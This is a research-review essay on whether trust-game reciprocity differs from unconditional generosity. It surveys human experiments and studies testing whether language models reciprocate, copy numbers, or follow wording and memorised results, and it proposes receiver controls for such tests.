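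The tests of the receivers give different results partly because they compare different things. The t-test compares averages, so a few very large returns can affect it strongly. The Mann-Whitney test uses only the rank order of the returns, so a $20 return counts for little more than a $12 one. The Epps-Singleton test checks for any difference between the two distributions, including in spread or shape, but is usually less likely to detect a simple rise in the average.

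The individual choices fit this explanation. Similar numbers of receivers gave something, 17 in the trust game and 13 in the control. The difference is much clearer among the 13 receivers in each treatment who got the full $30. Five of them returned $10 or more in the trust game, and only one did in the control. Cox's evidence for reciprocity therefore depends heavily on a few generous people, and a replication that happened to draw fewer of them could easily miss the effect.

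He also fitted a regression that allows for the limits on what a receiver can return, and estimated that each extra dollar sent raised the return by 68 cents more in the trust game than in the control (*p* = 0.034). This supports the t-test result but is not independent confirmation, because it uses the same 64 receivers.

### The receiver result fails online

Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity: A Replication*, repeated the three treatments online with participants in the United States recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Senders again sent less when receivers could not return anything. The receiver result did not hold, because receivers who got the money automatically did not give back significantly less than those whose partners had chosen to send it. Drucker and colleagues therefore see no clear distinction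 between reciprocity and a general concern for the other person's payoff.

They describe their study as the first attempt to replicate Cox with participants from outside a university, but an earlier one had the same outcome. In *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects*, Mayo, McCabe and Krueger (2020) recruited workers from Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They used the same numbers of pairs as Cox but cut the starting money from $10 to $1. Senders sent 62 cents in the trust game and 36 cents when receivers could not return any money (*p* = 0.001). Receivers returned 63 cents in the trust game and 54 cents in the control, a difference that was not significant in any of the three tests (*p* = 0.239 on the t-test).

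In the trust game, the online workers returned 34 percent of the money they got, and Cox's students returned 28 percent. The difference was larger in the control, where the workers gave back 29 percent and the students 12 percent. Reciprocity disappeared from the workers' results mainly because they gave almost as much when they owed nothing.

The same data show why returns that rise with the transfer are weak evidence of reciprocity. In the control, where no sender had chosen anything, Mayo and colleagues estimated that the median return rose by one cent for each extra cent "sent" (*p* = 0.001). A researcher who ran only the trust game would have seen returns rise with transfers and might have attributed the rise to gratitude.

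#### Possible explanations

Mayo and colleagues checked several differences between the internet and the laboratory. About half of the workers who started did not finish, but they dropped out at similar points in treatment B, which replicated, and treatment C, which did not. Adjusting for how well the workers understood the instructions made almost no difference. Also adjusting for waiting time and decision speed brought the estimate of reciprocity closer to significance (*p* = 0.070), but this is weak evidence given that they tried several versions of the model.

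Participants recruited online may differ from those in laboratories. *The Experimenters' Dilemma* (2021) compared laboratory participants with people from Prolific and Mechanical Turk in four games where players could cooperate. In every game, the proportion who cooperated was lowest in the laboratory and highest on Prolific. Laboratory participants cooperated much less in one prisoner's dilemma than in another with different payoffs, as earlier research would predict, but online participants did not. If more people online cooperate whatever the situation, online participants would also be more likely to give money to someone they owe nothing.

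Low stakes could have the same effect, since it is easier to be generous with 54 cents than with $5. Mayo and colleagues changed the stakes and the participants together, so their results cannot separate these explanations. In *Revisiting Trust and Reciprocity*, Mayo (2023) registered an experiment that could, with one group playing for $1 in person and another for $1 online, but the registration lists no results.

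Chance may explain a good deal too. If the true difference were exactly the $2.88 that Cox estimated, with the same spread of returns, an experiment of his size would find a significant difference only about two times in three. If the true difference were half as large, the experiment would find one about one time in four. A researcher would need roughly 45 pairs per treatment for an 80 percent chance of detecting the full effect, and 170 for half of it. The true effect is quite likely smaller than $2.88, because estimates that only just reach significance tend to be too large.

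Mayo and colleagues' result also does not clearly contradict Cox's. Their figures imply a 95 percent interval for the difference of roughly −20 to +40 cents, which includes Cox's estimate of 29 cents when scaled down to a $1 stake. Their experiment is therefore compatible with no reciprocity and with as much as Cox found.

Both attempts failed, which is still some reason to doubt that reciprocity generally makes up most of what receivers return. I would give most weight to the participants and the small original effect as explanations, because giving in the control rose by a large amount, which sample size alone does not explain well.

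### Small gifts, and senders who could have taken

Averaging over all transfers can also hide reciprocity. A receiver may see a sender who had $10 and sent $1 as stingy, and a receiver who resents this will return less than they would have in the control. Averaging this receiver with a grateful one makes both responses harder to detect. In Cox's data, at transfers of $4 or less, the receiver in the control gave more than the matching receiver in the trust game in three cases.

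Cox describes a gift-exchange experiment by Gary Charness in which workers contributed somewhat more on average when a random draw or an outsider set the wage than when the firm chose it. Part of this difference reflects reciprocity, because some workers contributed less when a firm had chosen to pay them badly.

The remedy is to compare receivers who face the same inequality. Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015), in *Trust and reciprocity*, extended Cox's design by adding the strategy method, in which players say in advance what they would do in each possible situation. This gives researchers responses to every transfer, including those that few senders choose. Di Bartolomeo and Papa found evidence of reciprocity after accounting for the initial inequality. They also asked players what they expected, and tested whether receivers departed from their plans when the actual transfer differed from the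 one they had expected.

In *Implications of Trust, Fear, and Reciprocity for Modeling Economic Behavior*, Cox, Sadiraj and Sadiraj used the moonlighting game to separate kind from unkind acts more directly. Both players start with 10 euros. The first mover can give up to 10, which the experimenter triples, or take up to 5 from the second mover. The second mover can then give money back at a cost of 1 euro per euro, or punish the first mover by paying 1 euro to remove 3.

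They ran this game at the University of Amsterdam with 30 pairs, along with versions of treatments B and C. In the control, they gave players their final starting amounts directly rather than giving everyone 10 euros and then adjusting the balances, which players might have seen as somebody's deliberate act.

Fourteen first movers gave money, 13 took some and three did neither. After a gift, second movers returned an average of 8.71 euros. In the control, second movers with the same amounts gave an average of 0.93 euros, and the difference was highly significant. Five second movers in each treatment received the maximum of 30 euros. All five in the game returned between 10 and 20 euros, while all five in the control kept everything.

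Responses to taking were less clear. Second movers removed an average of 4.54 euros from first movers who had taken from them, compared with 1.46 in the control, but this difference was not significant. Five of the 13 second movers removed money in the game and three of the 13 did in the control, where they may simply have disliked having less than the other person.

| Experiment | Average return in the game | Average given in the control | Control as a share of the game |
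|---|---|---|---|
| Cox, students, $10 stakes | $4.94 | $2.06 | 42% |
| Mayo and colleagues, online workers, $1 stakes | $0.63 | $0.54 | 86% |
| Cox and colleagues, students in Amsterdam, after a gift | €8.71 | €0.93 | 11% |

The Amsterdam result is the best evidence against the view that returned money is mostly unconditional generosity. It rests on only 14 second movers per treatment, but the difference is large enough that its 95 percent interval, about 4 to 12 euros, excludes zero. The effect is probably large partly because a gift is more obviously kind when the giver could have taken money instead. Keeping everything may also have felt less selfish to second movers in the control because they had the option of reducing the other person's money.

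The unconditional share of returned money runs from 11 to 86 percent, so no single figure applies generally. The share depends on who is playing, how much money is at stake, and what else the sender could have done. Researchers therefore can't subtract a figure for human players from what a language model returns, and have to run a control with the model itself.

### A receiver control for a language model

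The control is easy to write as a prompt. Suppose the sender has $10, sends $3 and keeps $7, and the experimenter triples the $3 to $9. The receiver now has $19. A researcher could describe this situation to a model in three ways, each in a fresh conversation:

- The other participant chose to transfer $3, which the experimenter tripled.
- A random draw transferred $3 from the other participant, which the experimenter tripled.
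- The model has $19 and the other participant has $7, with no mention of any transfer.

In every version, the model may then transfer any whole amount from $0 to $9. The version with no transfer is closest to Cox's treatment C. On its own it would be a poor control for a language model, because it removes the number 3 along with the sender's choice. A model that copies numbers would return $3 in the trust game and probably something else in the control, and the difference could look like reciprocity. The random draw keeps the number in the prompt and changes only who was responsible for the transfer. (A transfer of $5 would be a bad choice here, because the sender also keeps $5, so the number would appear in all three versions.)

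| Type of agent | Sender chose | Random draw | No transfer mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants equal payoffs | $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Copies the number sent | $3 | $3 | No number sent to copy |
| Repays kindness with an equal split, otherwise selfish | $6 | $0 | $0 |

The measure of reciprocity is the amount returned when the sender chose the transfer minus the amount returned when it was drawn at random, calculated separately for each transfer from $1 to $10. A transfer of zero is useless because the receiver has nothing to return. The researcher should repeat the comparison over many rewordings and use the same verb throughout. "Transfer" is better than "return", which suggests a debt. For similar reasons, the instructions in Amsterdam avoided words like "give" and "punish" and referred only to increasing or decreasing account balances.

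The researcher can run all the versions on the same model. Cox and colleagues wanted to do the same with people but knew that merely telling people about a second decision makes them more generous in the first.

A further version could borrow from the moonlighting game. The prompt would describe the same $3 transfer and add that the sender could have taken up to $5 instead. The amounts of money and the model's options would stay the same, so an agent that wants equal payoffs or copies numbers should not change its answer. An agent that responds to the sender's intentions might well return more. A researcher would need to check that the extra sentence does not change the answer after a random draw, because a model may react to the mention of taking without connecting it to anyone's choice.

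I found no study that has run the receiver control on a language model. Existing comparisons test the sender, as in Cox's treatment B. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 sent more in the trust game than when the receiver could return nothing, though the difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.05), and that smaller models such as Llama2-13b did not. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) also reports notably larger transfers when receivers could reciprocate. Both results suggest that a model acting as sender can take a possible return into account, but they do not show why a model acting as receiver gives money back. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports that models returned 23 to 32 percent in a trust game where people returned 17 percent. Without a receiver control, the higher figure may mean only that these models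 give more to anyone who has less.

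## The view that language models reciprocate in unequal roles

On this view, language models still return favours when they have to do so with a different act from the one they received, so copying cannot fully explain their behaviour. The evidence comes from both roles in the trust game, from agents that trade different goods, and from a choice game in which repeating the partner's choice helps the partner only half the time.

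The two roles in the trust game need separate treatment because a receiver has something to repay, while a sender moves first. Sending money to a stranger therefore shows trust, a willingness to risk money on what the other player will do. A sender who has seen how the partner treated other people is an intermediate case, since the sender can respond to that behavior but owes the partner nothing.

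A generous return may not show reciprocity, because the model might have given the same amount to any partner. One way to test each result is to ask whether a model that ignored its partner's choices would have produced the same numbers.

### What receivers sent back

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* reports the largest returns. Between November 2023 and January 2024, the researchers typed the trust game into the public versions of three chatbots, ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard (since renamed Gemini). They explained the rules, quizzed each chatbot on them and corrected its mistakes with worked examples. Each chatbot then played against itself, at first with no instruction about what sort of player to be.

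In this version, both players start each round with 12 points. The sender can send 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the amount triples before reaching the receiver. The receiver can then return any part of what it holds, including its original 12 points. The human figures come from an earlier laboratory experiment in which one of the same researchers, working with other colleagues, studied the effects of testosterone in 82 women.

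In the one-shot game, people and chatbots all sent about half their points. As receivers, people returned 17 percent of everything they held, Claude about 23 percent, Bard about 27 percent and ChatGPT-4 about 32 percent. In the first round of a six-round game in which partners stayed the same throughout, ChatGPT-4 returned 51 percent, people 34 percent, and Claude and Bard 17 to 21 percent.

These percentages look lower than the usual ones because they include the receiver's own 12 points. The table shows what two simple rules would give.

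| Points sent | Receiver then holds | Returns the number sent | Returns enough to make both players equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 4 (17%) | 8 (33%) |
| 8 | 36 | 8 (22%) | 16 (44%) |
| 12 | 48 | 12 (25%) | 24 (50%) |

ChatGPT-4 returned an average of 51 percent of its points, which is more than an equal split would require for any possible transfer. If a sender gave 4 points and the receiver returned half of its 24, the sender would finish with 20 and the receiver with 12. A receiver that copied the sender's number would return only 4 points, so copying cannot explain a return of that size.

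Claude and Bard are a different matter, because 17 to 21 percent is about what a receiver would return by repeating the sender's number. It is also what a receiver would return to make good the sender's loss, so the figures do not prove copying. They just can't count as evidence against it. (The human average in the one-shot game is no better in this respect.)

#### Did returns rise with the amount sent?

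Measured as a share of the receiver's points, the language models' returns barely rose when the sender gave more. Across the six-round game, when a human sender gave 10 percentage points more of the endowment, the human receiver returned a share about 3 points larger. The increase was 1 point for Claude, 0.3 for Bard and 0.2 for ChatGPT-4, which was not statistically significant. A receiver who aimed for an equal split would raise the share by about 2.5 points over the range from 4 to 12.

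ChatGPT-4 returned more points to more generous senders because it returned half of what it held, and half of 48 is more than half of 24. A receiver that always returns half would do the same wherever its points came from. So although ChatGPT-4 was the most generous receiver in the study, it gave the least sign of distinguishing a large favour from a small one.

The researchers repeated the game with a die that could end it early, and the pattern remained inconsistent. ChatGPT-4 now returned a share 1.1 points larger to senders who had given more, and Claude one 0.6 points larger, while Bard returned a smaller share. They conclude that such reactions look random rather than stable.

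ChatGPT-4 also returned more when further rounds were to follow, 51 percent compared with 32 percent in the one-shot game. People's returns rose by almost as much, from 17 to 34 percent. A player may return more to attract larger transfers later, so the increase would not meet Fehr and Gächter's definition of reciprocity.

The one-shot results are weaker evidence than the number of games suggests. The researchers collected 600 to 700 games for each chatbot, but they did so 30 at a time, in little more than 20 separate requests, and games within one request are unlikely to be independent. The chatbot also chose both the gift and the return, so it never faced a partner whose behavior it could not predict.

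Xie and colleagues also had models play repeated trust games, using 16 pairs of GPT-4 agents and 16 pairs of GPT-3.5 agents, with a different persona for each agent in a pair. The researchers looked for three patterns they had seen in 16 human pairs: the receiver usually returns more than the sender sent, the share of the tripled money returned changes by no more than 10 percent between rounds (except in the last), and the amounts do not fluctuate erratically.

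| Pattern | GPT-4 pairs | GPT-3.5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Return usually exceeds the amount sent | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Returned share stays stable | 14 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Amounts do not fluctuate often | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The top row is good evidence against copying numbers, because a copier would return the same amount it was sent. But it doesn't show why the receiver returned money. A receiver that always returned half the tripled money would show the first two patterns perfectly, even if a lottery chose the transfers, and would show the third whenever the transfers were steady.

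Both results are therefore consistent with a GPT-4 receiver that returns a roughly constant share of what it has. The model could produce either result without responding to whether the sender meant to be kind, and neither study ran a receiver control that could show whether kind intent affected its returns. The models are also old. The chatbots in the first study date from 2023, and Xie and colleagues tested the same generation.

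### Senders who could expect something back

Xie and colleagues tested senders more thoroughly by having GPT-4 play as 53 personas and write out its beliefs, desires and intentions before each decision. It sent an average of $6.90 out of $10 when the receiver could return money and $6.30 when the receiver could not.

The chance of a return therefore added 60 cents to what GPT-4 sent, compared with $2.34 for Cox's students. GPT-4 sent 91 percent as much when it could get nothing back, so it looked far more like an unconditional giver than the students did. Even the 60-cent difference relates only to what GPT-4 expects a receiver to do, so it doesn't show how GPT-4 would act as the receiver.

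Xie and colleagues also compared relying on a person with relying on chance. In one game, the model could take a fixed sum or trust another player who would cooperate with a probability of 46 percent. In the other, it could take the fixed sum or a gamble with the same chance of winning. GPT-4 agents trusted the person in 72 percent of cases and took the gamble in 21 percent, while people trusted in 54 percent and gambled in 29 percent. The model evidently treats a person differently from a lottery even when the odds match. But the other player had not yet done anything for the model, so this is a bias in favour of people rather than reciprocation.

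From the second round onwards, a sender can repay a receiver who has returned a lot by sending more. The chatbots in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* mostly did not do this. When the receiver's returned share rose by 10 points, human senders sent about 14 points more of their endowment in the next round. ChatGPT-4's and Bard's transfers hardly changed, and Claude sent about 2 points less on average.

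### Senders who see the partner's record

*Social Priors*, from October 2026, is the newest study covered here and tests senders who know how their partner has treated others. The researchers gave a model $10 and showed it three or ten of the other player's exchanges with earlier participants. The records showed the player returning either substantial sums (generous) or very little (exploitative).

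The researchers chose Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, partly because it fitted their hardware. They also trained two more versions of it on thousands of invented articles and reports, which described people as mainly using AI to help others (for the "prosocial" version) or to exploit others (for the "antisocial" version). They averaged 24 answers for each scenario.

A sender who sees a partner's record of returns cannot copy the partner's behavior, because senders cannot return money. The sender has to use the record of what the partner did with other people's money to decide how much of its own to risk. The model could still copy a number from the record, and a generous record contains larger numbers.

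To check whether a model was merely repeating a number, the researchers showed the records again with the same sums, but this time a random device decided how much was returned. Whatever the device did not return still went to the other player. A model that merely repeated a number would send the same amount in both versions.

| Model | Who decides the return | Sent after ten generous exchanges | Sent after ten exploitative exchanges | Difference |
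|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A person | $6.21 | $3.93 | $2.28 |
| Original | A random device | $5.13 | $3.64 | $1.49 |
| Prosocial | A person | $8.60 | $4.30 | $4.30 |
| Prosocial | A random device | $8.90 | $5.40 | $3.50 |
| Antisocial | A person | $7.26 | $0.08 | $7.18 |
| Antisocial | A random device | $8.98 | $7.19 | $1.79 |

All three versions sent more after a generous record. For the original model, about two thirds of the difference remained when a random device made the decision, and reciprocity doesn't explain that part because there was nobody to repay. The other 79 cents depended on a person having been responsible. This is weak evidence of reciprocity because it comes from a single copy of the model, with no estimate of how much the amount might vary.

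The antisocial version gives a much clearer result. After the same exploitative record, it sent 8 cents when a person would decide the return and $7.19 when a device would. The sums in the two records were identical, so the model was reacting to who had produced them. None of these studies gives a stronger sign that a model can take responsibility into account. The contrast was smaller when the researchers repeated the training with another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, whose antisocial version sent $1.50 to the person and $3.50 to the device.

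A selfish sender who felt no resentment could also refuse the person and try the device. Someone who has exploited ten people will probably exploit an eleventh, whereas a device that has produced ten bad results may have done so by chance. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem in their gambling comparison by stating the same probability for the person and the lottery, but their players had no record of past behavior.

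The amounts sent are also far from what a purely selfish sender would choose. Sending a dollar is profitable only if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled money, so a selfish sender who believed the records would send all $10 after a generous record and nothing after an exploitative one. The original model sent $6.21 and $3.93, respectively.

The length of the record also had an odd effect. After three exploitative exchanges, the prosocial and antisocial versions both sent nothing. After ten, the antisocial version still sent almost nothing, but the prosocial version sent $4.30. Neither a wish to repay people in kind nor a sensible forecast of their behaviour would explain why more evidence of bad behaviour made it more generous. The original model sent only $1.54 to a person with no record, less than half of what it sent after ten exploitative exchanges. The length of a record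 may therefore partly explain the larger amounts, whatever the record contains.

Even a clean result here would concern reputation, because the partner had been generous or mean to earlier participants but had never dealt with the model, which therefore had no favour to return. *Social Priors* also compares versions of models with each other, not with people. It is the best guide among these studies to how recent models behave as senders, but it does not test them as receivers.

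### Agents that trade different goods

Trade can also make copying useless. *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (Wang, Zhang and Chen, 2025) tests the ideas of the sociologist George Homans, who described social behaviour as an exchange in which people weigh rewards against costs. The test took place in a small economy of three agents, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Each agent produces a different resource and gets 15 units of it every round. One unit alone is worth 1, a pair of different resources is worth 4, and a set of all three is worth 9. The agents negotiate for up to three turns and then decide separately how much to hand over, so any of them can break a promise. The researchers ran the economy five times, for ten rounds each. An agent repays a partner with its own resource, so the repayment is a different act with a different good.

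The agents traded less with partners who had failed to deliver goods, and the drop grew with the size of the shortfall. Later exchange with a partner fell by 33 percent after a shortfall worth up to 5, by 65 percent after one of 5 to 10, and by 97 percent after one of 10 to 15. Trade grew as the agents gained experience of each other, with the median value exchanged rising from 3.83 in the early rounds to 6 in the middle ones.

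A model that ignored its partner's conduct would have kept trading after a broken promise, so the objection that defeats the trust-game averages does not apply to this result. The result does have two other weaknesses.

Self-interest could explain the agents' apparent reciprocity, because trade is very profitable. An agent that keeps its 15 units has goods worth 15. If every agent gives 5 units to each of the others, each ends up with five complete sets, worth 45. A selfish agent would honour such a deal to keep it going, and would stop dealing with a partner who did not deliver. The agents also broke more promises in the final rounds, when they had little future trade left to protect. An agent that valued repaying others for its own sake would have had no reason to break more of them near the end.

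The other weakness is that Wang and colleagues gave each agent an "affinity" score for each of the others, which rises after reciprocal exchanges and falls after unfair ones or broken promises. Agents with such scores will tend to treat partners better when those partners have treated them well, so the direction of the reaction is nearly built into the design, though its size may still be informative. For these results, the researchers compared the agents with Homans's propositions, not with people playing the same game.

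### Helping after help and after harm

Leng and Yuan's *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (2023) provides the evidence that best fits the definition of reciprocity, and it measures the response gap directly. A scripted player A first helps or harms player B. The model, as B, then chooses between two divisions of points, one of which is better for A.

One sample prompt shows why evidence of reciprocity requires a gap between B's choices when A has helped and when A had no choice. Option B1 gives A 200 points and B 400, while B2 gives A 600 and B 200. According to the prompt, A has no choice to make in this game. The model, playing B, chose B2 because it reasoned that B2 was fairer, and gave up 200 points even though A had done nothing for it. The same choice would have looked like gratitude if A had helped first.

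Leng and Yuan built pairs of options from payoffs of 0, 200, 400 and 600 points, using every combination in which the option that is better for A is no better for B. This gives 120 pairs. They ran each pair five times after help and five times after harm, which makes the 1,200 runs they report for each model. They asked the models to reason step by step and used a low temperature of 0.2, so repeating each of the 240 distinct situations five times probably adds little information.

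Leng and Yuan tested eight models, the latest from April 2024: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, four versions of Meta's LLaMA, and two models from Mistral. Seven helped significantly more often after A had helped than after A had done harm. The two GPT models had the largest gaps. In the LLaMA models and the larger Mistral model, Mixtral 8x7B, help rose by up to 20 percentage points. Mistral 7B, one of the smallest models, had no significant gap, and they suggest that it may have been unable to recognise A's intentions.

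Copying cannot account for these gaps, because the helpful option is B1 in 60 of the 120 pairs and B2 in the other 60. A model that always picks the option with the same number as A's would help in half the games after a kind act and half after an unkind one, for a gap of 0. The design in effect mixes ordinary and crossed labels equally, so the average of their gaps, R + C and R − C, is R, the part that comes from repaying.

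Simple unconditional giving doesn't explain the gaps either, because a model that helped everyone equally would have no gap.

A bigger problem is that reciprocity means giving something up, but in 48 of the 120 pairs B gets the same number of points from either option and so loses nothing by helping A. A model could ignore A's behaviour whenever helping would lose it points, respond to it in half of those 48 pairs, and still have an overall gap of 20 points. The results for the LLaMA models and Mixtral are therefore compatible with models that return favours only when they lose nothing by doing so. This could not explain a gap above 40 points, since those pairs make up only 40 percent of the total.

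#### Repaying a favour or rewarding good behaviour

A dislike of inequality could also produce a gap if A's help leaves B richer and A poorer. Cox's control removes this difficulty for human receivers.

Leng and Yuan ran a second version that happens to bear on it. Here the model plays a third person, C, who watches A help or harm B and then chooses how to treat A. A's act does not make C any richer or poorer. GPT-3.5, LLaMA 3 8B and Mixtral 8x7B nevertheless had gaps of about the same size as before. Having more points to share therefore does not seem to explain their behaviour. (If helping B had cost A something, a model that favours whoever has least could still have a gap in both versions.)

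The same finding makes it harder to call the behaviour repayment, because these three models treated a helpful A about equally well whether A had helped them or somebody else. Leng and Yuan point out that people usually respond more strongly to what others have done to them personally, although they ran no human group in these games. A model that rewards good behaviour regardless of who benefits still responds to kindness, and does so by choosing a suitable act instead of repeating one, but its response depends more on how A behaved than on whom A helped.

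Leng and Yuan provide fairly good evidence that several models from 2023 and 2024 treated kind partners better than unkind ones in situations where copying the partner would not have produced that difference. The evidence that the models gave up any of their own payoff to do this is weaker. It is clearest for the GPT models, if the difference in how they treated kind and unkind partners is larger than they could have produced without reducing their own payoff. None of these five studies tests a model from 2025 or 2026 as a trust-game receiver, a worker in gift exchange or the second mover in a sequential prisoner's dilemma. Their evidence on repayment therefore comes from older models, and they test recent ones only on whom a sender trusts.

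## The view that wording, recall and habit explain the behaviour

A model that returns a favour with a different act has done more than copy its partner, but it may still not be reciprocating. On the sceptical view, wording, recall and habit explain most of what looks like reciprocity. The word "cooperate" might prompt a kind answer whatever the payoffs are. The model might reproduce the answer to a famous experiment from its training data. Or it might help in this round because it helped in the last one.

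### Replacing Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested how much the names of the actions matter. Each of four open models played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with the payoffs used earlier. The prompt named the game, stated that both players defect in equilibrium, and told the models to maximise their own payoff and answer with one word.

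The researchers then changed the prompt in steps. They removed the statement about the equilibrium, then presented the game as a neutral task without naming it, then doubled every payoff and added 1, which leaves the incentives the same. Finally, they replaced the labels Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
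|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named, equilibrium stated | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Game named, equilibrium not stated | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Neutral task | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral task, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Neutral task, Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Cooperation among the three larger models changed little until the wording changed. It then fell to between 36 and 52 percent, although the incentives were the same, so the original wording must have produced much of the earlier cooperation. Llama-3-8B did the opposite. It almost always defected when the prompt named the game and cooperated far more when it did not, which suggests that it was following the textbook advice to defect instead of working from the payoffs.

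The last row is less certain than the others because it comes from only three to five runs per model, and the results varied widely between runs. When the models always gave their most likely answer, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round with Circle and Square. The larger models cooperated fully when they answered quickly, but when they reasoned step by step about the original prompt, Llama-3-70B defected almost every time and the two Qwen models usually did.

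Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also used a logit lens, which estimates how probable each answer is at each layer of a model. In Llama-3-8B, defecting was the more probable answer through about the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then jumped to 95 percent before falling to 39 percent at the final layer. The late jump disappeared when the actions were called Circle and Square, which is good evidence that the original words trigger it.

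They also claim that the size of the final correction matches how the models play when reasoning, but this is inconsistent with their own figures. Llama-3-70B had the most cooperative final reading, at 82 percent, yet defected most consistently when it reasoned.

These cooperation rates do not measure reciprocity, because when both copies of a model cooperate in all 50 rounds, neither has to respond to an unkind act. When a larger model instead played Llama-3-8B, which tended to defect, both players defected in nearly every round. So the word "Cooperate" did not make the larger models cooperate unconditionally. They answered defection with defection, but a model that just copied its partner's last word would have done the same.

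### Dilemmas with unfamiliar payoffs

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs and the labels Circle and Square to test whether the models cooperate in games they cannot have read about. Six were social dilemmas, in which each player does better by defecting but both would gain if both cooperated. The three larger models had cooperated every time in the named game, but cooperated in at most 39 percent of rounds in these six.

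The published payoffs also allow a rough comparison that bears on copying, because four of the six dilemmas are crossed-label games, in which A helps with one label and B with the other. In one of them, the players get 7 each if A picks the second label and B picks the first, but only 5 and 1 if A picks the first and B picks the second.

| Model | Cooperation in the two dilemmas with ordinary labels | Cooperation in the four dilemmas with crossed labels |
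|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95%, 31% | 2%, 1%, 0%, 1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 39%, 35% | 25%, 8%, 7%, 9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7%, 11% | 5%, 8%, 5%, 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0%, 0% | 1%, 0%, 0%, 1% |

Both Llama models cooperated more when the same label stood for the helpful choice for both players. If two players drift towards the same label, because they copy each other or both favour it, they can both end up cooperating only when that label means helping for both.

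This is only a hint, since the games also differ in their payoffs and just two have ordinary labels. There is also a counterexample in one of the crossed dilemmas, where Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in 98 percent of rounds when set to always give its most likely answer.

Low cooperation in the random games does not prove that the models lack kindness either, because they may not have worked out which option was kind. Across all 48 games, Qwen2.5-72B played close to an equilibrium in 42 percent of them and Llama-3-70B in none. A model that cannot find its own best option may well fail to find the best one for its partner.

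### Recognising a famous experiment

*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) points out that tests of strategic skill tend to use named games whose solutions appear thousands of times in training text, so a model can give the right answer without working it out.

The textbook trust game is open to the same doubt, because its $10 endowments and tripled transfer are easy to recognise even without the name. Published accounts contain both the selfish solution and the usual human result, so a model that has learned the human result could return a little over a third of the tripled money without considering what the sender did. Recall could also explain why GPT-4 returned such a steady share in Xie and colleagues' repeated games.

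*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) applied another kind of lens to a model's reasoning during a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Words such as "strategy", "behavior" and the Chinese for "some players" kept appearing in the early and middle layers. This suggests that the model recognises the task as an economic game, but the same words would suit almost any game, so they do not show that it recalls a particular result.

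A better test changes the game so that the remembered answer no longer makes sense. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* does this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of some points and a responder accepts or rejects it. Normally both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer, but in the altered version the responder gets 40 points for rejecting. People in the ordinary game would usually accept an offer of 37, which is close to an equal split, but in the altered version a responder who accepts it gets 3 points fewer than one who rejects it.

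The models play both roles in this design, so they might never make the offers for which memory and the new payoffs would lead to different decisions. The researchers therefore also show each model nine fixed offers, from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each. They classify the model by the share of its decisions that fit the new payoffs. A high share counts as following the payoffs, a low share as following the familiar script, and anything between as mixed.

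A similar change would work for the trust game. Suppose a receiver gets $15 from a transfer of $5, and the experimenter triples the first $2 of any return but destroys the rest. A receiver who wants to benefit the sender has no reason to return more than $2, while one that repeats the human average still returns $5 or $6. This test can detect recall, but it would still need a receiver control to tell repayment from generosity.

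By contrast, *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments reason instead of reciting. It gives three reasons: the models face opponents they cannot have met in training, they play differently from each other although they were presumably trained on the same literature, and their written explanations change as they learn about an opponent.

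These points are much stronger evidence against a model replaying a memorised series of moves than against it following a memorised rule such as tit-for-tat, which works on opponents the model has never met. Companies also train their models differently after the initial training on text, which could explain the different styles. The written explanations show that the models take in what an opponent does, but a model can write a plausible explanation for a choice it made for another reason.

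### Repeating one's own last move

A model's own past moves also appear in the prompt, so it may repeat them regardless of what its partner did. Han and colleagues measured both this habit, which they call persistence, and the model's response to its partner. Each of five commercial models played 2,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of itself.

Their method starts from four probabilities. Let *p*<sub>CD</sub> be the probability that an agent cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected, and define *p*<sub>CC</sub>, *p*<sub>DC</sub> and *p*<sub>DD</sub> in the same way, with the agent's own move first. The two contrasts are then

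reciprocity = (*p*<sub>CC</sub> + *p*<sub>DC</sub>) / 2 − (*p*<sub>CD</sub> + *p*<sub>DD</sub>) / 2

persistence = (*p*<sub>CC</sub> + *p*<sub>CD</sub>) / 2 − (*p*<sub>DC</sub> + *p*<sub>DD</sub>) / 2.

The reciprocity contrast compares how often the agent cooperates after its partner cooperated with how often it cooperates after its partner defected. The persistence contrast makes the same comparison for the agent's own last move. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on persistence, while an agent that always repeats its opening move would score the reverse.

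Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.9 after both players cooperated, 0.6 after only the agent cooperated, 0.4 after only its partner cooperated, and 0.1 after neither did. Its reciprocity is (0.9 + 0.4) / 2 − (0.6 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.30. Its persistence is (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 − (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.50. The agent responds to its partner's last move, but its own last move affects it more.

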